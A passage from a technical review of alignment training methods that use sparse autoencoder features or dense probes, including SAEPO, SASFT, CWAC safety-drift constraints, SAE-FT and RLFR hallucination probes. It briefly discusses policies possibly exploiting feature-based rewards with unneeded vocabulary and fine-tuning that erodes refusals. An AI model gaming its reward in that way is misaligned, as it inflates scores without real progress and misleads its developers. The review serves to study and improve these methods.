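| "height" in C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | $-1 + 3 = 2$ |
| "25" in C | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −2 | $-1 - 4 = -5$ |

Training now reinforces "height" even though C is wrong, because both correct rollouts use the height and D never mentions it. It does not reinforce the word "so", even though A is correct.

When half the answers in a group are correct, the ordinary advantage has a magnitude of about 1, while the feature term has a standard deviation of about 2. For a typical token, the features therefore have more influence than whether the answer was right.

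SAEPO adds a signal to GRPO without changing the answer check or the KL penalty, and the finished policy runs without the SAE. Some rollouts get no feature score. For example, the only correct rollout in a group gets none because there is no other correct rollout to compare it with. As in ordinary GRPO, questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong provide no contrast.

### What the score stands for

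Ideally, a token's credit would be the change it makes to the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer. SAEPO estimates this indirectly. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on the question, $\bar{k}$ the average similarity between the token and the other rollouts, and $P_k$ the success rate when each rollout counts in proportion to that similarity. Zhao and colleagues prove that, on average,

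$$s^+ - s^- = \frac{\bar{k}\,(P_k - p)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

For "24" in the example, $\bar{k}$ is 0.75 and $P_k$ is 60%, so the formula gives $0.75 \times 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.3$, as in the table. A token scores well when the rollouts that resemble it succeed more often than usual. The method works to the extent that resembling successful rollouts indicates progress towards success. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE's training objective does not guarantee this.

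"Sparse Autoencoder Features as a Compact Training Signal for Language Model Alignment" also reports which features had the highest and lowest average scores on algebra and geometry problems. High-scoring features respond to words for calculation, coordinates and solid shapes, while low-scoring features respond to punctuation and to words such as "if", "so" and "is". The proofs suggest that training would not discourage these small words everywhere, because an update on average shifts probability only between the tokens that could come next at the same point. If every sensible continuation there has an equally low score, the low scores cancel out. A small word loses probability only where the policy could have written something with a higher score.

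This leaves open whether a policy can gain credit by adding subject vocabulary that the solution doesn't need. Policies trained with SAEPO do write longer responses, but Zhao and colleagues don't examine why.

### Results on mathematics and programming

Zhao and colleagues tested SAEPO on three base models with two algorithms. One is GRPO, and the other is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that limits how far an update can move the probability of a whole response instead of a single token. They also ran three other methods of token-level credit. KTAE counts how often each token occurs in correct and wrong rollouts, THR uses changes in likelihood, and GTPO uses the policy's uncertainty. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks, with the best of the three rivals in each case:

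| Model and algorithm | Maths: plain | Maths: best rival | Maths: SAEPO | Code: plain | Code: best rival | Code: SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 35.56 | 36.72 | 38.68 | 8.47 | 8.61 | 9.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSPO | 36.63 | 37.12 | 39.55 | 7.69 | 7.37 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 48.43 | 47.74 | 49.97 | 12.11 | 12.99 | 17.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | 47.73 | 47.23 | 50.15 | 13.03 | 11.70 | 16.60 |
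| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | 35.29 | 38.75 | 41.92 | 8.25 | 8.79 | 10.32 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSPO | 41.71 | 40.13 | 43.07 | 10.16 | 9.01 | 12.08 |

SAEPO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons. For Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, Zhao and colleagues trained with two more random seeds. Over the three seeds, plain GRPO averaged 36.0% and SAEPO 39.3%, and the worst SAEPO run beat the best GRPO run by more than two points. This is better evidence than FPO's win rates, where most differences could have been due to chance.

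The averages exaggerate the gain somewhat, because small benchmarks count as much as large ones. On Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, seven more correct answers on the 83 problems of the AMC benchmark account for 1.4 points of the 3.1-point average gain. If every problem counted equally, accuracy would rise from 53.4% to 55.4%, or 57 more correct answers out of 2,878. The largest gain in the table, 6.6 points on OLMo, is also measured against an unusually weak GRPO run. With SAEPO, GRPO only matches plain GSPO on that model.

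SAEPO's accuracy also depends on its settings. On Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics accuracy was 36.8% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 35.8% with $\alpha = 4$, and using an SAE at layer 15 instead of layer 21 gave 35.9%. The last two results are no better than plain GRPO. Zhao and colleagues measured these variations on the same benchmarks as the main results, so a developer who tunes SAEPO for a new model may need a similar search to find equally good settings.

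GRPO with SAEPO also trained faster on Qwen3-1.7B, taking 1.35 hours to match the training accuracy that plain GRPO reached after 5.66 hours. But training the SAE took about eight hours, so the method saves time overall only when the same SAE is used for several runs.

### Reversed signs and planted errors

If the score carries information about success, reversing it should lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues multiplied every score by $-1$ and trained Qwen3-1.7B again, and average accuracy fell to 25.48%, ten points below plain GRPO. Accuracy dropped from 63.2% to 37.8% on the difficult MATH-500 benchmark but stayed at about 75% on the easier GSM8K. This shows that the direction of the score matters, but it doesn't establish what the score measures, since a superficial pattern shared by correct rollouts would produce the same result.

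A second experiment addressed that question by having a larger model, Qwen3-32B, change one step in a finished rollout, either adding an error (such as 8 × 3 = 25) or correcting one. A separate pass of the same model confirmed each change without being told which version was the original. Zhao and colleagues then recomputed the scores of the edited tokens. They also cut off both versions after the edit and had the policy finish each one 32 times.

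| Edit | Number of edits | Change in score, in standard deviations | Policy's success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an error | 304 | −0.58 | 74% → 17% |
| Correct an error | 120 | +0.16 | 15% → 32% |

Both changes in score are statistically significant, so on average the score responds to whether a step is right. The response to corrections is weak, though, and because the figures are averages over many edits, they don't show how often the score would be wrong about an individual step. Part of the effect may also come from how often a token appears in correct rollouts, since a wrong number such as 25 is rare there whatever features it activates. However, KTAE already uses counts of this kind, and it scored lower than SAEPO in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues also tried raw activations instead of features and got a much smaller gain.

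### SASFT: a penalty for drifting towards another language

Developers can use SAEPO without knowing what any feature means, but to penalise a particular behaviour they first have to find out which features are associated with it.

Multilingual models sometimes slip into the wrong language, for example by putting a few Chinese characters in an Arabic answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does little to prevent this, because its training responses contain no examples of the mistake. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that the value of the SAE feature for Chinese rises over the tokens before a slip into Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction at the last token before the switch made these slips less common, while subtracting the feature for English had little effect.

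Intervening in this way while the model generates text requires large changes, which can damage other abilities. They therefore moved the correction into training. They first rank features by how much more active they are in one language than in the others, then add a penalty to the SFT loss. Let $g_s(h)$ be the value that the encoder computes for feature $s$ before it sets low values to zero, and let $\mu_{s,j}$ be the average of that value on text in language $j$. To discourage switches to language $L$, with features $\mathcal{S}_L$, the loss is

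$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{j \neq L,\; h \sim j}\Big[\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_L} \max\big(0,\; g_s(h) - \mu_{s,j}\big)\Big]$$

Text in language $L$ itself is exempt, so the model can still write it when it should.

Suppose the Chinese feature has an average value of $-2$ on English text. A token with a value of 3 adds 5 to the penalty. A token with a value of $-0.5$ adds 1.5, even though the feature is inactive on that token. FPO's constraint can't act on an inactive feature, but SASFT can push the value down before the feature becomes active. Setting the threshold to zero instead of the average removes this advantage, and it worked less well in most tests. In one setting on Gemma 2 2B, it even raised the share of responses that switched to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%.

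Deng and colleagues trained five models to avoid switches to Chinese, Russian and Korean, with a larger and a smaller dataset for each language. They compared SASFT with GRPO, using a reward for staying in one language, and with an output penalty, which lowers the predicted probabilities of tokens from the unwanted language. These are some of the results for the larger dataset, as the percentage of responses that contain an unwanted switch:

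| Model | To Chinese: SFT | To Chinese: output penalty | To Chinese: SASFT | To Korean: SFT | To Korean: output penalty | To Korean: SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 3.45 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
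| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

SASFT at least halved the rate in 23 of the 30 combinations of model, language and dataset. Five of the seven weaker results are for Chinese. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced switches to Chinese by only 31% with the larger dataset and 26% with the smaller one, barely more than GRPO did. GRPO had a lower rate than SASFT in two of the 30 cases, although Deng and colleagues write that SASFT consistently outperforms it.

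The features add a signal that SFT lacks, but they are not the only possible source of one. The output penalty, which uses the model's ordinary probabilities and needs no SAE, also reduced switching in most cases. SASFT had a lower rate than the penalty in all 30 cases. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the rates are low and some of the gaps are tiny.

SASFT had mixed effects on other abilities. Across five models and seven benchmarks, it raised 19 scores compared with SFT, lowered 15 and left one unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.1 points on programming and 3.1 on general knowledge but lost 2.3 on logical reasoning. Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on general knowledge and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The other two methods changed scores by similar or larger amounts, so many of these changes may reflect differences between training runs.

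Deng and colleagues got better and steadier results by applying the SASFT penalty to several layers at once, whereas additional layers made FPO worse. FPO's penalty holds the strongest features of a layer near their old values, whatever they represent, while SASFT's affects only a few language features and leaves the rest of each layer free to change.

### Bad rollouts on purpose

A penalty like SASFT's is risky when a feature has good uses as well as bad ones. *Qwen-Scope* encountered this problem with endless repetition, in which the model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. It found the relevant features by comparing activations at each repeated token's first and last occurrence, which removes differences that come from the token itself. Strengthening these features made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition.

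However, the same features were also active when the model repeated a user's question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the features in training could have damaged these useful kinds of repetition, so the team used reinforcement learning instead of a SASFT-style penalty.

The researchers had already tried and failed to use features in reinforcement learning to produce better rollouts. Steering did not give the policy the precise chain of steps that a hard problem requires, and it could make the text less fluent, a flaw the policy might then learn to imitate. Bad rollouts are easier to produce, and awkward wording does no harm in text that the policy learns to avoid.

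The resulting method steers one rollout per group with the repetition feature at every step, so that rollout is likely to get stuck in a loop. The policy generates the other rollouts normally. All the rollouts then go through the usual reward and update in DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

The failure rarely appears in ordinary training. If one response in 1,000 gets stuck, fewer than one in 100 groups of eight contains an example, whereas steering one rollout in each group puts a likely example in every group. Steering also changes the advantages of the normal rollouts. If the seven normal rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the steered one earns 0, the steered rollout gets an advantage of $-2.65$ and the others get $+0.38$ each. If the eighth rollout had also succeeded, all eight would have had an advantage of zero. The policy therefore learns from easy questions that would otherwise give no training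 signal.

The steered text does not come from the policy's own distribution, and the published algorithm does not correct for this. The update is therefore a biased estimate of how to raise the average reward. This bias may matter little if the only aim is to make loops less likely.

*Qwen-Scope* measured repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts while training three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. With steered rollouts, the share of repetitive responses fell sharply early in training and reached a very low level in all three models. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact figures.

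Results on standard benchmarks are less consistent. On MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, the new method raised scores by 5.6, 2.3 and 5.8 points over the models before reinforcement learning, while ordinary reinforcement learning changed them by −0.3, +0.8 and +1.1. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the new method lowered scores by 1.9, 2.1 and 0.7 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning changed them by −2.2, −0.6 and +0.3.

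This method uses features to help produce training examples that the policy would almost never write by itself. The existing reward then scores those examples, and the features never enter the loss. The comparison doesn't establish that an SAE is necessary, because a simple program could also make a repetitive rollout by copying one sentence many times. Steering may produce loops that look more like the policy's real failures, since the policy itself writes the text, but the team did not test this.

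### CWAC holds safety features in place

Features can also protect a behaviour a model already has. Fine-tuning a chat model for a task such as sorting news articles often makes it more likely to answer harmful requests, even if the new data are harmless. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC).

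The activation constraint resembles FPO's. Before fine-tuning, they run harmful prompts through the original model and store the values of the 100 features most closely linked to safety. During fine-tuning, each batch of task examples comes with a few of these prompts, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \big\|z_b - z_b^{\text{base}}\big\|^2$$

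where $B$ is the number of harmful prompts in the batch, $z_b$ contains the current values of the 100 features on prompt $b$, and $z_b^{\text{base}}$ contains the stored ones. The harmful prompts enter only this term, so the model doesn't learn to answer them. The rest of the activation can change freely as the model learns the task.

The weight constraint, which doesn't use an SAE, applies to the output matrix $W$ of the MLP in the middle layers and allows only changes $\Delta W$ that keep the matrix's output on harmful prompts nearly the same. For example, if harmful prompts always produced inputs of the form $(a, 0)$, training could change the second column of $W$ but not the first. In practice, the method finds directions in which the inputs from harmful prompts hardly vary and restricts the updates to those.

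Peng and colleagues argue that both constraints are necessary because a layer's output can change through its weights or its input activations. These aren't independent, since the activations on a given prompt change only when weights in earlier layers do. A better reason to combine the constraints is that the weight constraint covers only one matrix per layer, and the feature constraint can catch changes that come from all the other matrices.

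They fine-tuned four chat models on three tasks and measured the percentage of responses to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. In the main experiment, CWAC lowered the average for Llama 3 8B from 66.0% to 9.8%, compared with 17.6% for the best rival method. Task accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning on all four models. A separate experiment tested each constraint alone. The averages below come from its results for the individual tasks, because two of the averages that Peng and colleagues print don't match those results:

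| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Feature constraint only | Weight constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 19.7% | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 31.9% | 19.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The feature constraint clearly protects refusals, but the weight constraint alone does better on every model. On Mistral 7B, the weight constraint alone also beats the two combined. On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the feature constraint improves the result by a further six to seven points. But ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B gives 66.0% in the main experiment and 52.2% in this one, so differences of a few points between the constraints may not be reliable.

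CWAC also reduced unsafe responses when the task data contained harmful examples. When 5% of the data for a sentiment task was harmful requests with compliant answers, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe responses 72.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.5% of the time with CWAC. When half the data was harmful, the rate with CWAC rose to 30.8%.

The features add a constraint to a loss that had none. They also need somewhat less computation than a KL penalty on the same prompts, because the stored values replace a second model or a table of probabilities. Fine-tuning takes less than 10% longer, and training the SAE takes a one-off 6.5 hours. Peng and colleagues caution that they tested mainly explicit harmful requests, so protection against subtler attacks is uncertain.

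### SAE-FT keeps an image model's vocabulary

SAE-FT applies a similar constraint to CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. CLIP can classify a photo without further training by comparing the photo's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a fire truck". Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, raises its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3%. But the fine-tuned model is worse at recognising the same kinds of objects in some other collections. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy falls from 77.7% to 71.3%.

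Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to keep the fine-tuned model within the set of features that the original model used for the same image. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in the image's vector, $\Delta s$ the change in its sparse code, and $s_k$ the new value of feature $k$ out of $p$. They add two penalties to the classification loss:

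$$\lambda_{\text{res}}\,\big\|\Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s\big\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k\ \text{inactive before}} |s_k|$$

The expression inside the first penalty is the change in the SAE's reconstruction error, which FPO's constraint leaves out.

The second penalty applies only to features that were inactive in the original model. Suppose an image of a pirate ship originally has the values 3 for "schooner" and 2 for "pirate ship". Fine-tuning can change these to 2 and 4 without a penalty from this term, but the term penalises activating a feature for an unrelated concept. The SAE keeps a fixed number of active features, so a new feature would push out an old one. The method therefore encourages the model to change the strengths of the concepts it already used.

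On ImageNet, SAE-FT reached 82.9%. Its average over four collections with different kinds of images was 64.6%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of this gain doesn't depend on features, though. Morelli and colleagues also tried penalties on the vector itself, with no SAE in the loss:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the four other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of absolute changes (L1) | 82.8% | 64.3% |
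| Penalty on the squared length of the change (L2) | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalty based on the main directions of variation (PCA) | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Using the features takes slightly more computation than the simpler calculation they replace, but it gives control over what changes. After SAE-FT, 78% of the original active features were still in use, compared with 67% after the L2 penalty. Morelli and colleagues consider this control, and the ability to see which concepts changed, the main benefit. They describe the gain in accuracy over direct penalties as marginal.

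SAE-FT and the L2 penalty differed most clearly in accuracy on photos from wildlife cameras, where the original CLIP model is weak and has to change a lot. On pictures from new camera locations, SAE-FT scored 38.1 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1.6 across three training runs, and the L2 penalty scored 34.7. The two methods tied on satellite images.

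## Are sparse features better training signals than dense activations?

When Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a penalty on the image vector itself preserved accuracy almost as well as one that used its sparse features. In any method where an SAE supplies the training signal, the original activation might likewise have worked just as well. Researchers call that activation dense because nearly all its numbers are non-zero. They usually read it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property.

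### What an encoder can add

An SAE computes its code $f$ from the activation $h$ and nothing else, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. For any property $Y$, such as whether a claim is true,

$$I(Y; f) \le I(Y; h)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In practice the code contains less, because SAEs fail to reconstruct part of the activation.

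The inequality applies only to the best possible use of each signal, so a simple method may still do better with the sparse code than with the dense activation. One reason is that sparse codes can be easier to compare. Suppose all of a model's activations share a large component, and two unrelated tokens have the activations $(10, 2, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 2)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, although they share only that component. An SAE whose offset accounts for the component could give them the codes $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, which have a similarity of 0.

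This matters for SAEPO because its temperature of $\tau = 0.05$ makes the weight of a match rise steeply with similarity. A perfect match gets only about twice the weight of the unrelated token with the dense activations, but almost 500 million times the weight with the codes. However, subtracting the average activation would have the same effect here without an SAE.

Sparsity could also reduce noise, because the encoder sets weak values to zero. It might make a reward harder to exploit, if it prevented a policy from raising its score through an unrelated concept whose direction overlaps with the rewarded one. And people can read a list of named features more easily than a few thousand numbers. These benefits are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

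### SAEPO without the SAE

The most direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B with SAEPO's credit rule but compared tokens in different ways. In one run they used the raw activations. In another set of runs they trained three encoders on 32,275 of the policy's own rollouts, each with 65,536 outputs. One was an SAE, one was an autoencoder with no sparsity, and one was a network that learned to predict whether the rollout was correct. These are the average accuracies on the six mathematics benchmarks:

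| Basis for comparing tokens | Encoder's training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | – | 35.56% |
| Raw activations | – | 36.53% |
| SAE features | Web text | 38.68% |
| Network that predicts correctness | Policy's rollouts | 35.40% |
| Autoencoder without sparsity | Policy's rollouts | 38.50% |
| SAE features | Policy's rollouts | 40.12% |

Raw activations gain 1.0 point over plain GRPO, about a third of what features gain. Features lead raw activations by 2.15 points, but 1.95 of those points come from eight more correct answers on two small benchmarks. Raw activations do better on two of the other four benchmarks. If every problem counted equally, features would lead by about 26 correct answers out of 2,878, or 0.9 points.

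Zhao and colleagues ran the raw version with only one random seed. Its result is close to those of their three plain GRPO runs and about two points below the worst of their three SAEPO runs, which suggests a real difference at these settings.

The settings may favour the SAE, though. Zhao and colleagues kept the same scoring rule for the raw activations and don't report tuning the temperature $\tau$ separately for them. Their SAE also subtracts a learned offset before encoding, while the raw version uses the activations unchanged. Such choices affect SAEPO's accuracy, which was 36.7% with $\tau = 0.01$ and 39.3% with $\tau = 0.02$. With four active features per token, the SAE reached only 36.54%, the same as the raw activations.

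The comparison between the two autoencoders is fairer, because they had the same width and training data. The SAE scored 1.6 points higher, or about 65 more correct answers if every problem counts equally. But the dense autoencoder gained 2.9 points over plain GRPO, almost two thirds of the SAE's 4.6-point gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning a wide code, and a smaller part from sparsity. Each encoder again had only one run.

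The third encoder learned to predict correctness, but Zhao and colleagues used its internal code to compare tokens and never used its prediction as the score. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that probes make bad rewards. Zhao and colleagues also report no run with a random encoder, which would show how much the features' content matters.

A smaller, informal experiment with Qwen3.5-4B did use a dense direction as a reward. It compared ordinary GRPO with two versions that added a bonus to the reward for the final answer. One bonus came from ten SAE features more active in correct solutions and ten more active in wrong ones. The other came from a dense direction that separated correct from wrong solutions. After 100 training steps, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 76% with the feature bonus, 65% with the dense-direction bonus and 74% with no bonus.

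The 11-point gap is uncertain because the test had only 100 questions and each version had one run, with the same seed. Its standard error is about 6 points if we treat the two results as independent. The features came from layer 18 and the raw direction from layer 13, so the two signals differed in more than sparsity. The features beat ordinary GRPO by only two questions. At most, the experiment shows that a direction can predict correctness and still work poorly as a reward.

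### RLFR: rewards from dense probes

The strongest case for dense probes comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), uses no SAE. They use "feature" to mean anything a probe can read from the activations.

Checking a long factual answer is expensive. It may contain dozens of claims, and a judge model has to search the web for each one. Prasad and colleagues therefore had a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a set of examples and trained probes to imitate its verdicts. The pipeline has four steps:

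1. The policy answers a question that calls for many facts. One probe locates the passages that contain a checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
2. When that probability is high, the policy looks at the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a suitable response.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The program multiplies the probe's score by two ratings from the original model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic.
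4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. An extra term keeps corrections and retractions close to a ratio of 60 to 40, because retracting is easier to learn.

The probes keep running when the finished system writes an answer. For each claim they flag as suspicious, the policy generates 32 responses. The program picks the most common action among them and inserts the highest-scoring response with that action into the text.

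This system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, so 100 false claims would become 42. Without the probes, the trained policy makes 10 fewer false claims. It avoids another 35 because it writes more carefully once its answer contains corrections. The corrections themselves resolve the other 13 of the 58, after subtracting any new errors they introduce.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this reduction. The untrained model already achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and corrections inserted in the text. The trained policy achieved about the same reduction when its corrections were left out of the text. A large share of the reduction therefore comes from using the probes as monitors, and a developer who deploys the policy without them keeps only the 10-point improvement.

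In one test of the finished system, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. When Prasad and colleagues picked the best of 256 responses by probe score, the success rate was nearly 15 points higher than when they picked by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about the quality of a response that its ratings don't reflect.

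Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about \$3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost \$344,064, or 90 times as much. This comparison covers only the rewards during training, not the cost of having Gemini label the examples for the probes. An SAE-based reward could save a similar amount, since encoding an activation takes little computation, so the comparison supports reading rewards from activations in general.

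The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it did not get its result by making fewer claims. Gemini rated its answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original model's, except for a 2-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but the policy could still have learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

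RLFR shows that a dense probe can be good enough to train on, but its experiment includes no version with sparse features, so it doesn't show that a probe beats an SAE.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Researchers have compared sparse features and dense activations much more systematically outside training. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page. It used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

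For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those features. The competing methods, which used the dense activation, included logistic regression, a small neural network and three other standard classifiers.

With several SAEs and 113 tasks, some SAE probe will beat the other methods on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by simulating a developer who, for each task, tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation data and then measures it on new test data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the available methods should raise the average test score.

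It didn't. With plenty of balanced data, the developer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected sparse features to help more in difficult conditions, where a probe on thousands of dense numbers might fit noise. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 5% to 95%, and training data with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. (For the flipped labels they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were unreliable too.)

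SAE probes also often generalised worse when the text changed. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) After translation into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature is inactive on the French phrase. A developer who penalised a feature based on its English label could leave the same behaviour unchanged in other languages.

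Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues traced a possible reason to the way each method combines tokens. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probe took each feature's maximum over the whole text and the dense probe still used only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the dense side an attention probe, which also reads every token:

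$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t^\top v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t^\top q}}{\sum_{t'} e^{h_{t'}^\top q}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from it. When this stronger baseline was included, SAE probes performed best in 8.7% of cases. RLFR's probes also use attention.

In one case, a single feature was less affected by wrong labels than the other methods, which matters because preference data often contains them. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a 128-feature probe did, and much more often than dense logistic regression. A feature learned without labels has less opportunity to pick up labelling errors. But all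 the methods had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

### SAEs with random parts

Sparse features could still be preferable if they correspond to the model's real concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether the usual tests can show that they do. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, then trained three kinds of constrained SAE. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second had a random encoder that was fixed except for its thresholds. In the third, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

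They compared these with ordinary SAEs on several measures. The description score again measures how well a feature's description predicts its activity. One-feature probing measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept. The editing test swaps feature values between subjects, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The rows below use different SAE types and sparsity levels, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

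| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | 30% of features above 0.7 |
| One-feature probing | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most worrying for alignment training. An SAE with tens of thousands of features will have some that match a given concept by chance, even if the feature directions are random. Methods that look for a feature by contrasting two sets of examples could therefore find a convincing candidate in an SAE that has learned little about the model's concepts.

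The other results are less damaging than they look. Among the handicapped SAEs, the one whose directions can move comes closest to full training, and it can learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAEs with fully fixed parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

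They also trained SAEs on artificial activations, built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, some far more often than others. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were ones that were often active. If real models behave similarly, an SAE could miss the rare behaviours that a developer wants to penalise. However, the artificial data is unusually crowded, and its directions occur independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text.

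### How reliable are the SAE benchmarks?

A benchmark that random features can pass may be a poor benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. He repeated the tests on the same SAE with different seeds, tracked the scores during SAE training, and, where possible, checked the scores against known features in artificial data.

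Two measures failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the features for one class and checks whether only that class's probe loses accuracy. Spurious Correlation Removal switches off features to remove a misleading association from a classifier. When the tests switched off 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. At its standard setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation had no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Karvonen's mixed results for SAEs tuned on model outputs came partly from tests of this kind, so those results deserve little weight.

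The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Its score for the same SAE typically changed by only 0.001 to 0.002 with a different seed. This supports their negative result, which rests on a broad set of tasks. But it was hard to distinguish variants of one SAE design even with this measure. In Chanin's artificial tests, probing with 16 features was more than 99% accurate on single concepts for almost every SAE, even though some SAEs had recovered the true features much better than others. Such an easy test could also hide a difference between trained and random features.

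Developers choosing an SAE for alignment training therefore can't rely on a small benchmark lead. Differences in the training results, such as the gap between SAEPO's two autoencoders, are more informative.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

A feature that reliably separates good from bad responses may still detect something other than quality. Nagilla trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, and several controls showed that its features for good reasoning largely tracked whether a solution was finished.

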